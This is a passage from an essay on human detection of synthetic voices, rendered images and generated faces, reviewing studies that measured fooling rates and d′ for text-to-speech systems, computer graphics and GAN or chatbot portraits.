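| 23 | 384 | 25 |
| 11 | 384 | 25 |

Five of the top 11 were human recordings and six were synthetic voices, which makes 30 pairs of one human and one synthetic voice. At least 28 of those pairs had counted as ties in the original test, which a reader could have taken as evidence of parity.

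The narrower range of quality probably explains only part of the increase from 2 to 25. The original listeners were Japanese, whereas the later ones were all native English speakers, who may have noticed more mistakes. Among the four later tests, the number of differences rose when the number of ratings per system rose and stayed the same when the number of ratings stayed the same. The correction for multiple comparisons may also have been stricter in the larger tests.

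The ratings are better evidence of the bias. In the original test, nobody gave any sample from the top 11 systems a 1, but when listeners heard only those 11, they gave many 1s. The best Blizzard entry of 2011 originally scored 4.12, then about 3.2 when rated among 23 systems and 2.8 when rated among 11. The last two tests used the same kind of listeners and the same number of ratings. Listeners still gave high scores more often than low ones, so they kept some sense of absolute quality.

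Cooper and Yamagishi end with the apparent decline of Tacotron 2, which scored 4.53 in its developers' study, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. The scores aren't comparable, because the studies had different listeners, sentences, training data and vocoders, but Cooper and Yamagishi suspect that better competition lowered the later scores. As voices improve, researchers stop including bad ones in their tests, and listeners spread the remaining voices over more of the scale. Scores can then stay level or fall while the technology gets better. The gap to human speech within a single test is more informative, though it also depends on which other systems are tested.

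### Asking listeners whether the voice is real

A fooling rate avoids most of these difficulties, as long as researchers measure it for human recordings too. For *The State Of TTS* (2025), Varadhan, Thomas and colleagues played clips one at a time to 135 native speakers of American English and asked whether each clip was human or machine. They told the listeners which faults to notice, such as unnatural pauses, so the listeners were fairly alert.

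The researchers chose open-source systems whose developers claimed human-level speech. StyleTTS2's developers had reported that listeners slightly preferred it to human recordings from a standard dataset, by 0.28 on the comparative scale. In the new test on the same dataset, listeners took StyleTTS2 for human 61% of the time and real recordings 78% of the time, which implies a d′ of about 0.5. F5-TTS's developers had reported a similar preference, of 0.31, on a different dataset. Across three datasets in the new test, listeners took F5-TTS for human 47% of the time and real recordings 74% of the time.

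Most of the speech in those datasets is read aloud, and some of it is monotonous or poorly recorded, so a generator has less to imitate. Varadhan and colleagues therefore repeated the test with expressive, conversational speech by professional voice actors, and added two commercial systems, PlayHT and ElevenLabs. The table's d′ values are based on the overall rates, and its last column gives average MUSHRA ratings.

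| Voice | Judged human | d′ from human speech | MUSHRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlayHT (commercial) | 71.5% | −0.02 | 85 |
| Human recordings | 70.7% | – | 75 |
| ElevenLabs (commercial) | 69.9% | 0.02 | 80 |
| F5-TTS (open) | 50.3% | 0.54 | 71 |
| GPT-SoVITS (open) | 44.6% | 0.68 | 68 |
| XTTS (open) | 41.8% | 0.75 | 77 |
| StyleTTS2 (open) | 38.6% | 0.83 | 71 |
| VoiceCraft (open) | 30.5% | 1.05 | 49 |

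The commercial voices matched human ones within the precision of the test. Each rate has a margin of error of about four points, so a true d′ of up to about 0.2 remains possible for ElevenLabs. The open systems were well behind. Listeners rated the quality of XTTS, one of them, above that of the human recordings but took it for human only 42% of the time. King thinks that when synthetic speech outscores real speech, the usual cause is a carelessly designed test, such as one that uses human clips cut from the middle of a longer recording, which sound odd alone.

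In a smaller test, 15 listeners also gave reasons for calling a clip machine-made. They could choose several from a list of nine.

| Fault named | Open systems | Commercial systems | Human recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice sounds digital | 36.1% | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| Pauses in odd places or of odd length | 22.8% | 6.7% | 4.0% |
| Flat delivery | 20.6% | 5.1% | 2.2% |
| Odd pitch | 17.2% | 5.6% | 5.8% |
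| Emotion that doesn't fit | 11.4% | 3.3% | 3.1% |
| Lack of human quirks, such as breaths | 11.4% | 2.2% | 2.7% |
| Mispronounced words | 9.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Skipped or repeated words | 7.6% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Audible digital glitches | 5.2% | 0.7% | 0.4% |

These answers don't fit the idea of one last flaw very well. Digital voice quality was the most common complaint about the open systems, but listeners also named every other fault far more often than they did for human speech. If people noticed the nine faults independently, the formula from the previous section predicts they would catch 80% of the open systems' clips. In the main test they caught 59%, so the faults probably tend to occur together, and a clip that sounds digital is likely to sound flat as well. Even under that formula, fixing the digital sound alone would have lowered detection from 80% to 69%.

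Every fault in the commercial systems had fallen to roughly the human level. The test included no earlier versions of these systems, so we can't tell from it whether the faults declined gradually.

### Voice clones without breaths

Two products from one company can fall on opposite sides of the threshold. In October 2024, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues tested two kinds of ElevenLabs voice for *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025): generic voices that the software invented to match a given age, gender and accent, and clones of particular people, made from about four minutes of recordings each. Each experiment had 50 British listeners and 40 voices of each kind, and each voice spoke one sentence.

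Listeners judged the generic voices human 41% of the time and the real voices 81% of the time, with an average d′ of 1.30. When a second group heard clones instead, the figures were 58% for the clones and 62% for the real voices, with a d′ of 0.10. That was not significantly different from zero. A third group heard all three kinds of voice, and for the clones d′ came out at 0.13, which was significant. Clones had therefore reached the threshold in one experiment and narrowly missed it in the next, though the two estimates are almost the same. (The researchers also report a d′ of 2.93 for the generic voices in the third experiment, which is hard to reconcile with rates of 39% and 72%. Those imply something closer to 0.9.)

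The real voices were the same 40 recordings throughout, but listeners judged them human 81%, 62% or 72% of the time depending on what else they heard. Convincing clones apparently made people doubt real voices. Range-equalizing bias concerns rating scales, but context evidently also affects how people answer a simple question about whether a voice is human.

Lavan and colleagues found no hyperrealism, the effect in which people judge generated items real more often than genuine ones. Some voice clones sounded more real than the people they copied, but clones as a group did not.

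They had also removed background noise, breaths and other sounds from every clip, human or synthetic. They left out human recordings with stumbles and regenerated synthetic clips with audible faults. They reasoned that a deceiver would also pick out good clips, and that treating both kinds alike was fair. But the cleaning removed features that human speech has and synthetic speech may lack. The clones matched human voices reading single sentences with the breaths removed, which are easier to match than ordinary speech.

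### Tests from 2026

Results from more recent experiments vary widely, mostly because of the human speech used for comparison. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, asked 22 people to judge 16 short clips of scam calls, half of them made with PlayHT's software. Only 37.5% of the answers were right. They report a d′ near zero, but accuracy that far below 50% would normally mean that listeners heard a difference and got it backwards. The scripts for both the software and the human speakers included "uh", "um" and pauses, and people reading out scripted hesitations may well sound fake. The study used only two human speakers and two synthetic voices, so the result may also reflect those four voices more than speech in general.

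Other studies find that listeners can still distinguish synthetic voices from real ones to some extent. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an experiment by Barrington and colleagues in which people judged a cloned voice and the original to be the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, they were right about 60% of the time. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports that synthetic voices fell short of real people in spoken conversation, even when the synthetic voices read scripts very similar to human dialogue.

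The hardest recent test of synthetic speech comes from *Beyond the Benchmark*, a study of the open voice-cloning system Qwen3-TTS that Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues published in October 2026. Listeners heard a real clip from a recorded meeting and a clone saying the same words, and had to pick the real one. Guessing would have made them wrong half the time. They chose the Qwen3-TTS clone in 35.6% of rounds with one cloning method and 27.0% with the other, equivalent to a d′ of about 0.5 and 0.9. For three other systems, the rate was 9% at most. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only three listeners, all annotators from the same workplace, but the clones clearly fell short of the threshold.

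F5-TTS appears both here and in the study by Varadhan and colleagues, possibly in different versions. Its d′ of 0.54 in the earlier test predicts that it would fool listeners in about 35% of pairs, but it fooled them in only 1%. Hearing both clips together probably helped listeners, but the meeting recordings must also have made a large difference. All three listeners said they noticed background sounds, such as other people talking, that only the real clips contained. Two mentioned breathing and microphone noise, which Lavan and colleagues had removed.

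Anyone who wanted to deceive could add office noise to a clone in a few minutes, so Qwen3-TTS might do much better in this test without any improvement to its voice. The listeners' other clues would take more work to remove. All three noticed that clones tended to keep a steady pace where real speakers sped up and slowed down, and two found them emotionally flat on recordings of acted dialogue. Flat delivery was already a fault of the statistical voices of the 2000s.

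## Computer graphics: rendered images mistaken for photographs

Rendering means computing a picture from a description of shapes, surfaces and lights. Engineers write the rules for how light behaves in the scene, so when a rendered picture looks fake, they can often work out which rule is wrong or missing. Finding the cause is much harder when a neural network made the picture. Computer graphics is a good place to check whether fixing one last flaw ever makes fakes suddenly pass as real, because engineers have spent decades fixing its known flaws one at a time.

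Rendered boxes passed for real ones in a laboratory in the 1980s, but film-makers did not produce a digital human face that critics accepted until about 2008. Several years later, ordinary people could still tell rendered portraits from photographs fairly well.

### The Cornell box

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Computer Graphics Imagery*, Meyer, Rushmeier and colleagues (1986) compared a real scene with a rendering of it. At Cornell University they built a box open on one side, with one red wall, one blue wall and the rest white, and put two small blocks inside. Twenty people looked at the box and at its rendered image on a television monitor, side by side, and nine of them chose wrongly when asked which was real. Ten of the twenty worked in Cornell's graphics laboratory, and the other ten had little or no experience of rendered pictures.

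The experiment's conditions favored the rendering. Everyone looked through the backs of two large studio cameras, which showed both scenes upside down and blurred them enough to make small flaws less obvious. The monitor couldn't match the brightness of the lamp in the box's ceiling, so the researchers hid the lamp behind a flap. All the surfaces were matt. Meier's 2009 thesis, *An evaluation of the quality of contemporary ray tracing methods*, revisits the experiment and lists the matt surfaces and simple shapes among its limits.

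Twenty judgments are also very few. With eleven correct, the plausible range for true accuracy runs from 32% to 77%, so the test can't rule out a d′ of 1. The judges' true accuracy would have had to be about 80% for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting better-than-chance accuracy.

The judges did see differences. Many wrote that the shadows were fuzzy in one picture and distinct in the other, and that the corners of the ceiling were brighter in one. They apparently didn't know which kind of shadow to expect from a computer. If someone had told them that this program blurred shadows, they might well have picked out the rendering.

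### Light that bounces

The Cornell rendering simulated the light that matt surfaces reflect onto each other, which most earlier pictures left out. Older programs calculated the brightness of each point from the lamps alone and added a constant amount of "ambient" light everywhere. Ray tracing improved on this by following reflections between shiny surfaces, but it still ignored light bouncing between matt ones. Meyer and colleagues considered pictures made without any of this bounced light "obviously computer generated". Simulating it is called global illumination.

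Their method, radiosity, came from engineers' calculations of heat transfer. It divides the scene into small patches and treats each as equally bright from every direction. For patch i,

Bᵢ = Eᵢ + ρᵢ Σⱼ Fᵢⱼ Bⱼ,

where B is the light leaving a patch, E is the light it emits itself, ρ is the fraction of incoming light that it reflects, and Fᵢⱼ depends on how the two patches face each other. Every patch's brightness depends on every other's, so the computer has to solve all the equations together.

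Bounced light can make up most of the light in a scene. In a closed room whose surfaces reflect 80% of the light that reaches them, the total light falling on the surfaces is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 times what the lamp emits, so a program that counted only direct light would miss four fifths of it. Meyer and colleagues measured a smaller effect in their box when they replaced the white left wall with a blue one. Light readings on the left side of the opening fell to about 75% of those on the right. A program that ignored bounced light would have predicted equal readings, but radiosity came within about 7% of the measurements.

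The experiment doesn't show how much global illumination helped fool people, because the judges never saw a version without it. With a renderer, an experimenter can easily switch off one effect, leave everything else unchanged and test the picture again. This isolates the effect more cleanly than the component swaps described earlier for synthetic voices.

### Sharp shadows and smooth cubes

In *Measuring the Perception of Visual Realism in Images* (2001), Rademacher, Lengyel and colleagues changed one visual property at a time and asked people whether each image was "real" or "not real". Rademacher's dissertation on the same experiments, *Measuring the Perceived Visual Realism of Images* (2002), gives the full results. Most of the experiments used only photographs of simple objects, though participants were told that any image might be computer-generated. Two experiments used only rendered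 images.

| Change | Images | Participants | Judged real, before and after | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth surfaces to rough | Photographs | 18 | 39% to 71% | Yes |
| Smooth surfaces to rough | Rendered | 7 | 27% to 77% | Yes |
| Hardest shadows to softest | Photographs | 18 | 47% to 59% | Yes |
| Hardest shadows to softest | Rendered | 7 | 38% to 77% | Yes |
| Fewest objects to most | Photographs | 9 | 73% to 53% | No |
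| Cubes only to mixed shapes | Photographs | 9 | 60% to 64% | No |
| One light to four | Photographs | 6 | 46% to 36% | No |

People called photographs of smooth, spray-painted cubes real only 39% of the time, and a flawless rendering of those cubes would presumably have done no better. So a physically accurate rendering won't necessarily look real, and a rendering can more easily match a photograph when the scene is plain. The fuzzy shadows in the Cornell rendering were an error, but they may have made it look more real.

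Blurring the shadows in rendered images produced the closest thing to a measured jump from a single fix. With perfectly sharp shadows, 38% of judgments were "real". When Rademacher gave the shadows a slightly blurred edge, 1.5 degrees wide, that rose to 72%. Widening the blur to about 10 degrees added only five more points. The rise was much gentler in the photographs, where even the hardest shadows had a little blur. A perfectly sharp shadow requires a lamp with no width, which doesn't exist, so the jump may have come from removing something people never see in real life.

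These percentages show which cubes looked more real than others, but they aren't ordinary fooling rates. People who expect a mixture of photographs and rendered images are likely to sort whatever they see into two groups, and in both surface experiments participants called slightly over half the images real. We therefore can't conclude that 77% of people would have taken the rough rendered cubes for real beside a photograph, and only seven people took part.

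### Skin

Realistic faces required a separate fix, because standard programs modeled light as leaving a surface at the point where it arrives. That works for painted wood but makes skin look hard, because much of the light that reaches skin enters it, scatters, and comes out somewhere else.

Researchers knew this, but simulating it took too much computation. Jensen told Computer Graphics World (2001) that programs had to follow individual particles of light, which can scatter hundreds of times in skin or milk before they emerge. In *A Practical Model for Subsurface Light Transport*, Jensen, Marschner and colleagues (2001) reduced the work by calculating exactly only the light that scatters once and approximating the rest with a diffusion formula. They checked the results against measurements of real materials, including skin. Their accompanying animation, *Rendering Translucent Materials*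 (2001), presented the method as a way to get rid of "the traditional hard computer graphics look".

Digital faces in films improved over the following years, but they had other flaws. In *Creating a Photoreal Digital Actor*, Alexander, Rogers and colleagues (2009) described where each earlier attempt fell short.

| Production | What worked | What still looked wrong or stayed out of view |
|---|---|---|
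| *The Jester* (1999) | Movement and emotion | No pores, unrealistic shine |
| Disney's Human Face Project | Movement and lighting | Skin not translucent |
| *The Matrix* sequels (2003) | Still renderings | Less realistic skin in motion, mostly distant shots |
| *Spider-Man 2* (2004) | The way skin reflects light | No emotional close-ups |
| *Beowulf* (2007) | Still renderings | Waxy skin |

Alexander and colleagues had built a digital face themselves, so they had some interest in finding fault with the others. Still, the faces on their list seem to have fallen short for different reasons. Some teams had convincing movement and poor skin, and others had the reverse. Several of these films simulated translucent skin, but the faces still weren't fully convincing, and the *Beowulf* team's simple version of the technique made the skin look waxy.

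Rendered faces became convincing in still images before they did in motion. Both *The Matrix* sequels and *Beowulf* had impressive still renderings, but the characters looked less convincing when they moved or spoke. Animators have to get wrinkles, eyes and lips right in every frame, and viewers can also notice errors in timing that don't appear in any single frame.

### Digital Emily

Alexander and colleagues filmed the actress Emily O'Brien and replaced her face with a digital copy. They photographed her in a rig of 156 lights with polarizing filters, which let them separate the shine on her skin from the light scattered inside it. They used these photographs to build three-dimensional scans of 33 expressions, detailed enough to include pores and fine wrinkles. An animation system then matched the digital face to the video of her performance. Her hair, ears, neck and body remained real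 footage.

Scanning prevented many errors that artists would otherwise have had to find by eye. The scans captured, for example, how the pores on the actress's cheek stretched and became shallower when she pulled her mouth sideways. The team still had to make many repairs. They found a generic set of teeth much less believable than a scan of her own, and they had to blur the line between eyelid and eyeball because it looked too sharp. One artist spent about three months adjusting the rendering.

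Alexander and colleagues write that people generally accepted the result as a real face. Their web page, *The Digital Emily Project*, quotes an enthusiastic critic of face capture who said that it "completely bypasses all my subconscious warnings". Such praise doesn't test whether people can detect a rendered face. Rademacher distinguishes active judgments, in which people set out to decide whether an image is real, from passive ones, as when a film-goer suddenly notices a bad special effect. A digital actor in a film only has to seem real to viewers making passive judgments.

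The amount of work required varied enormously. The jobs that the Emily team listed add up to about seven person-months for 90 seconds of animation, not counting years of work on the tools. *The Curious Case of Benjamin Button* (2008) reportedly took more than 200 person-years to create an aged Brad Pitt, and won an Academy Award for its visual effects. With so much work involved, almost no one but a big studio could make a convincing digital face.

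Rendering speed improved quickly. The Emily team had rendered their images offline, modelled only the front of the face, and never shown it in a tight close-up. *Digital Ira* (Alexander, Fyffe and colleagues, 2013) presented a face designed to work in close-up and from any angle, which a two-year-old graphics card could draw at 180 frames per second. Its makers called it photoreal, as developers often do. According to *EEG Based Analysis of the Perception of Computer-Generated Faces* (2016), graphics researchers still had no agreed standard for measuring how realistic a face was, so it is hard to say how much realism, if any, was lost to make Ira fast.

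### Portraits on trial

Some of the best measurements came from researchers interested in criminal evidence. After a 2002 US Supreme Court ruling, people accused of possessing child abuse images could claim the images were computer-generated, and jurors might have to decide whether that was true.

Holmes, Banks and Farid (2016), in *Assessing and Improving the Identification of Computer-Generated Portraits*, collected 30 rendered portraits from graphics websites, all made between 2013 and 2015. They matched each with a photograph of someone of similar age, sex, race and pose, and equalized brightness and contrast. In a single-item test, 250 online workers judged whether each of the 60 images was rendered or photographed, at sizes from 100 to 600 pixels. A second group of 250 did the same after seeing 20 other portraits labeled with the correct answers.

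Farid and Bravo had run a similar test on portraits rendered between 2007 and 2010. The table combines the results with figures from *How Realistic is Photorealistic?* (Holmes, 2015), an undergraduate thesis on the same experiments. The bias measure, β, is 1 for a judge who favors neither answer and higher for one who leans toward answering "photograph".

| Portraits and judges | Average d′ | Average β | Rendered portraits caught at about 100 pixels |
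|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2010, untrained | 2.46 | 2.37 | 75.5% |
| 2013–2015, untrained | 1.64 | 2.46 | 52.3% |
| 2013–2015, briefly trained | 1.73 | 1.51 | 67.4% |

d′ fell by about a third between the two sets of portraits. (The thesis gives the earlier value as 2.32, which would make the fall slightly smaller.) That is substantial progress in five or six years, but the newer portraits were still far from the indistinguishability threshold. A d′ of 1.64 implies that people would pick the photograph from a pair 88% of the time, compared with 96% for the older portraits. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier researchers had removed the backgrounds and each team chose its own images.

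Training raised the share of rendered portraits that people caught more than it improved their ability to tell renders from photographs. At 100 pixels, the share caught rose from 52% to 67%, recovering most of the loss since the earlier test. But sensitivity (d′) at that size went from 1.45 to 1.42, so the gain came from people answering "computer generated" more readily. The figures imply that they also mistook about 17% of the photographs for renders, up from 8%. Training did seem to help more with the largest images, where d′ rose from 1.68 to 1.91. Averaged over all sizes, it restored only about a tenth of the sensitivity lost since the earlier test.

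The judges may also not have tried very hard, since they earned a flat 50 cents however well they did. *Identifying Computer-Generated Portraits* (Mader, Banks and Farid, 2017) found that suitable incentives significantly improved performance, but still described people as fairly good at the task.

Results for individual portraits varied much more than the averages suggest. About a dozen of the 30 rendered faces fooled more than half of the untrained viewers. They took the most convincing one for a photograph 77% of the time, compared with about 91% for the typical photograph.

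### No single giveaway

Holmes also tested whether one part of the face showed that a portrait was rendered. Another 250 people saw the same images with everything dimmed almost completely except the eyes, nose, mouth, a cheek or the hair.

| Visible part | d′ |
|---|---|
| Eyes | 0.94 |
| Mouth | 0.87 |
| Hair | 0.61 |
| Cheek | 0.51 |
| Nose | 0.49 |

Holmes concluded that isolating features made people worse at the task. These results also give a rough test of the last-flaw idea. If judges pooled these five clues perfectly, their d′ would be 1.59 by the formula from the second section (the square root of the sum of the squares), close to the 1.68 that people achieved with the whole face. Making the eyes flawless would lower the pooled d′ only to 1.28, and paired accuracy from 87% to 82%.

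The close match may be partly luck. The dimmed parts were still faintly visible, the five regions don't cover the whole face, and badly rendered skin would affect several of them at once. But people could evidently find something wrong almost anywhere they looked. A study by Balas and Tonsager, described in Neuroscience News' *Real or Fake?*, is consistent with this. They found that skin mattered about as much as the eyes, which they had assumed were the key to telling real faces from artificial ones.

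So the portraits of the mid-2010s probably needed more than one further fix to pass as photographs. If d′ had kept shrinking by a third every five or six years, it would not have reached 0.25 until around 2040, though that trend rests on only two data points. But by 2022 people could no longer tell faces made by neural networks from photographs. Those networks learned directly from photographs, so nobody had to fix the flaws one by one.

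### The uncanny valley

In 1970, the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people like a robot more as it becomes more humanlike, until it is nearly human but still noticeably wrong. At that point they find it eerie and like it much less, but they like it again once the remaining differences disappear. Mori called this dip the uncanny valley, and critics have since applied the idea to digital actors.

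Film reviews offer some support for Mori's idea. A *Variety* writer thought the characters in *Beowulf* looked "eerily close to storefront mannequins", a complaint reviewers wouldn't make about an obvious cartoon. Experiments have given mixed results. In some, people liked nearly human faces less than plainly artificial ones, while in others they liked faces more as realism increased, fairly steadily. Researchers often make the in-between faces by blending a photograph with an artificial face, which can leave doubled edges that look eerie for reasons unrelated to Mori's idea. People may also dislike mismatches, such as lifelike skin around lifeless eyes. If so, a face could avoid the valley if its parts improved together.

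People also disagree about what counts as crossing the uncanny valley. In *Achieving Photoreal Virtual Humans in Movies, Games, and Virtual Reality*, Debevec, who helped build Digital Emily, dates the crossing to somewhere between *Final Fantasy: The Spirits Within* (2001) and *Benjamin Button* (2008), when digital actors became "believably real". Farid sets a stricter standard in *This Month in Generative AI* (Content Authenticity Initiative, 2024), under which a figure leaves the valley only when people can't distinguish it from a real person. By that standard, the portraits that Holmes and colleagues tested years after *Benjamin Button* were still in the valley, even though they were still images. But their artists had far smaller budgets than a film studio, and the people judging them were looking for fakes.

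The uncanny valley, if it is real, could make progress look sudden to audiences without making realism itself improve suddenly. Mori's curve describes how much people like a figure, and d′ could fall smoothly while liking dropped and recovered. A studio that expects audiences to recoil from a nearly human face has good reason to make cartoons, or show its digital doubles only at a distance, until it can make more convincing faces. Holmes attributes the spread of cartoon characters in early computer animation partly to technical limits on realism. Audiences would then see few of the intermediate faces, so the first convincing one would look like a sudden advance.

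Complaints about eeriness might therefore warn a forecaster that convincing faces are getting close, but they give little indication of how close. Reviewers could have called *Final Fantasy* eerie seven years before *Benjamin Button*, and *Variety* made that complaint about *Beowulf* only one year before.

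## Generated faces

In 2022, people did no better than chance at telling faces made by a neural network from photographs. In late 2025, people judging portraits from two newer and far more popular generators were right 85% of the time. Either the generators got worse at making faces, people got better at judging them, or a difference between the tests matters more than either change.

### How an adversarial network makes a face

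In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two neural networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a picture is a real photograph. At first the generator's pictures are meaningless. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to better separate real pictures from generated ones and adjusting the generator so that the discriminator rates its pictures as more likely to be real. Farid explains in *How realistic are AI-generated faces?* that this continues until the discriminator can't distinguish the generator's faces from real ones.

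The two kinds of adjustment pull a single quantity in opposite directions:

V = average of log D(x) + average of log(1 − D(G(z))),

where x is a real photograph, z is a list of random numbers, G(z) is the picture the generator makes from it, and D is the discriminator's estimate. Adjusting the discriminator raises V, and adjusting the generator lowers it. If generated faces matched real ones perfectly, the best possible discriminator would give every picture a probability of one half.

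Training a GAN therefore amounts to running a single-item test millions of times with a program as the judge. The program and a human judge may detect different flaws, though, so a GAN can still produce faces with flaws that people see easily.

### From obvious fakes to StyleGAN2

HYPE, the benchmark described in the first section, provides the best record of early progress because Zhou and colleagues used it to test four GANs the same way. Each GAN had 30 judges. To qualify, judges had to get at least 65% of both real and generated images right, and they then earned two cents for every correct answer. The d′ values below are calculated from the separate error rates for generated and real faces.

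| Generator | Published | Face size in pixels | Judgments wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | 2017 | 64 | 3.8% | 3.7 |
| BEGAN | March 2017 | 64 | 10.0% | 2.6 |
| ProGAN | October 2017 | 64 | 40.3% | 0.5 |
| StyleGAN | December 2018 | 64 | 50.7% | 0.0 |
| StyleGAN | December 2018 | 1,024 | 27.6% | 1.2 |

Most of the drop happened in the seven months between BEGAN and ProGAN. ProGAN's developers trained it on tiny pictures first and added finer detail in stages, which made large, sharp faces possible. This looks like a jump in progress, but it's hard to be sure because the size of the drop depends a lot on which systems Zhou and colleagues included. WGAN-GP and BEGAN, for example, came out in the same year and differed by a full point of d′. The study also tested nothing from before 2017, so there is no earlier rate of progress to compare this with. Improvement within a single generator,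 StyleGAN, was gradual. At three successive points in its training, judges were wrong 29.5%, 45.9% and 50.3% of the time.

Judges could still clearly tell full-size StyleGAN faces from real ones, even with the truncation trick, a setting that avoids unusual faces by keeping the model's random inputs close to their average. Without it, judges were wrong only 19.0% of the time, a d′ of about 1.8.

StyleGAN2 followed in 2020 and removed the blobs like water droplets that had marred StyleGAN's pictures. Sophie Nightingale and Farid asked 315 people to judge whether faces were real or generated by StyleGAN2. Each person saw 128 faces, one at a time, half of them real. Farid reports that participants were right 48.2% of the time. In another summary of the experiment, Nightingale, Agarwal and colleagues report a d′ of −0.09 and practically no bias toward either answer.

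Accuracy on full-size faces had fallen from 72% to 48% in one generation, though differences between the tests probably explain some of the fall. Zhou and colleagues had screened their judges and picked photographs at random, while Nightingale and Farid matched each generated face with a similar-looking photograph and avoided photographs with complicated backgrounds or other people. *AI Hyperrealism* (Miller, Steward and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding by Shen and colleagues that generated and real faces became indistinguishable once the background was removed. But a study by Lago and colleagues (2022) supports the general trend. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) reports that the study found newer faces deceived people more than older ones, and that people sometimes judged them more realistic than photographs.

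StyleGAN2's faces passed as real despite visible flaws. Farid lists mismatched earrings, lopsided glasses and impossible shapes in the background. The eyes also sit in the same position in every picture. Farid says people look mostly at the eyes and mouth and often miss glaring mistakes elsewhere. Untrained judges didn't know where to look for the flaws, so the faces became indistinguishable to them before those flaws were fixed.

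### Faces that look more real than photographs

Accuracy averaged 48.2%, but it differed greatly between groups of faces. Miller and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people had judged White generated faces human 69.5% of the time and White real faces only 52.2%. For all other faces, the rates were 50.5% and 51.3%. Accuracy was therefore about 41% on White faces, which made up a quarter of the total, and about 50% on the rest.

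This is hyperrealism, which voice clones as a group did not show. Miller and colleagues found it again when they showed the White faces to 124 White Americans, who judged 65.9% of the generated faces to be human, compared with 51.1% of the real ones (d′ = −0.49). Participants who misjudged more of the generated faces tended to be more confident.

Their explanation starts with StyleGAN2's training photographs, about 69% of which showed White people. Generators tend to reproduce what is most common in their training data, so White generated faces should be especially typical. Psychologists often picture faces as points in a space, with typical faces clustered near the centre and distinctive ones further out. Faces near the centre seem familiar and are easy to forget.

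To test this, the researchers had 610 other people rate the same faces on 14 qualities, without telling them that some were generated. They rated the generated faces as more average, more familiar, more attractive and less memorable than the real ones. Judges in the earlier experiment had tended to take familiar, forgettable, well-proportioned faces for human, which misled them on this set. Averageness itself, however, had no measurable effect on judgments once the other qualities were taken into account. The truncation trick fits the explanation, since keeping StyleGAN close to the average made its faces more convincing, although it may also have removed some badly malformed ones. A direct test would compare generators trained on equal numbers of faces from each group, which Miller and colleagues recommend.

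These judges' d′ of −0.49 means they saw a difference but misread it. Someone who reversed all their answers would be right about 60% of the time. A simple program sorted the faces into real and generated with 94% accuracy using only the human ratings, without the pictures. StyleGAN2 had crossed the threshold for untrained judges, but they could still learn a lot about telling its faces from real ones.

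### What training achieves

Nightingale and Farid gave 219 new people a short lesson on typical flaws and told them after every face whether they had been right. These participants were 59.0% accurate (a d′ of about 0.46). *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Bray and colleagues in which three kinds of training produced accuracies of around 60%, against 51% without training, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) mentions a more encouraging experiment from 2025, in which people did better after learning about flaws, seeing how the software builds a face, or both.

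Gray and colleagues also tested super-recognizers, people who are exceptionally good at recognizing faces. The generated faces came from StyleGAN3, the successor to StyleGAN2. In about five minutes of training, participants were shown the flaws in six faces, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth, and practised on ten faces with feedback. Each figure in the table comes from a separate group of 61 to 76 people.

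| Judges | Single-item d′, untrained | Single-item d′, trained | Paired accuracy, untrained | Paired accuracy, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | −0.49 | −0.07 | 42% | 48% |
| Super-recognizers | 0.02 | 0.74 | 54% | 64% |

After training, ordinary people went from being systematically wrong to performing at chance, and super-recognizers went from chance to being right nearly two thirds of the time. Because both groups improved by a similar amount, Gray and colleagues think super-recognizers' natural advantage comes from something other than spotting rendering flaws. Part of the benefit of training may have come from looking longer, since trained participants in the single-item test took almost twice as long over each face.

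Seeing a real face alongside the generated one didn't help much. Trained super-recognizers scored 64% in a paired test, below the 70% expected from a d′ of 0.74 under the formula in the first section.

### The portraits people could spot

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, ran their test online from August 2025 to January 2026. Each of 1,664 people judged 20 portraits, of which ten were photographs, five came from ChatGPT-4o and five from Google's Imagen 3. On average they were right 85.2% of the time, and at least half of them scored 90% or better. (This is the experiment whose results by age appear in the first section. A later count of the same data has three more participants.)

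The photographs came from Flickr-Faces-HQ, which also supplied the real faces for the tests of StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3. The generators had changed most. StyleGAN makes only faces in the style of its training photographs, whereas ChatGPT and Imagen can make a picture of almost anything from a written request. Farid had suspected, but not tested, that faces from the newer kind of generator were slightly less realistic than GAN faces.

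People using phones detected 88% of the Imagen portraits and 80% of the ChatGPT ones, while people using computers detected 92% and 83%. Accuracy fell with age more steeply on phones, by 0.6 percentage points for each year of age compared with 0.2 on computers. These detection rates are far above 48%, which could suggest that people had learned to recognize generated faces.

### One chatbot, opposite results

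In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) also tested ChatGPT portraits against photographs from Flickr-Faces-HQ. Their 110 participants were right 43% of the time, with a d′ of −0.50, compared with about 1.9 for ChatGPT portraits in Kim and Kim's test.

| | Kim and Kim | Kramer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Volunteers who came across the test online | Paid participants |
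| Practice with correct answers | Four portraits | None |
| Instructions to ChatGPT | Describe a photograph, then make a portrait from the description | Make a new person in the same setting as a photograph |
| Editing of the portraits | White patch over one corner, as on the photographs | Colour, brightness, contrast and blur adjusted to match the photograph |
| Share of ChatGPT portraits caught | 80% | About 20% |

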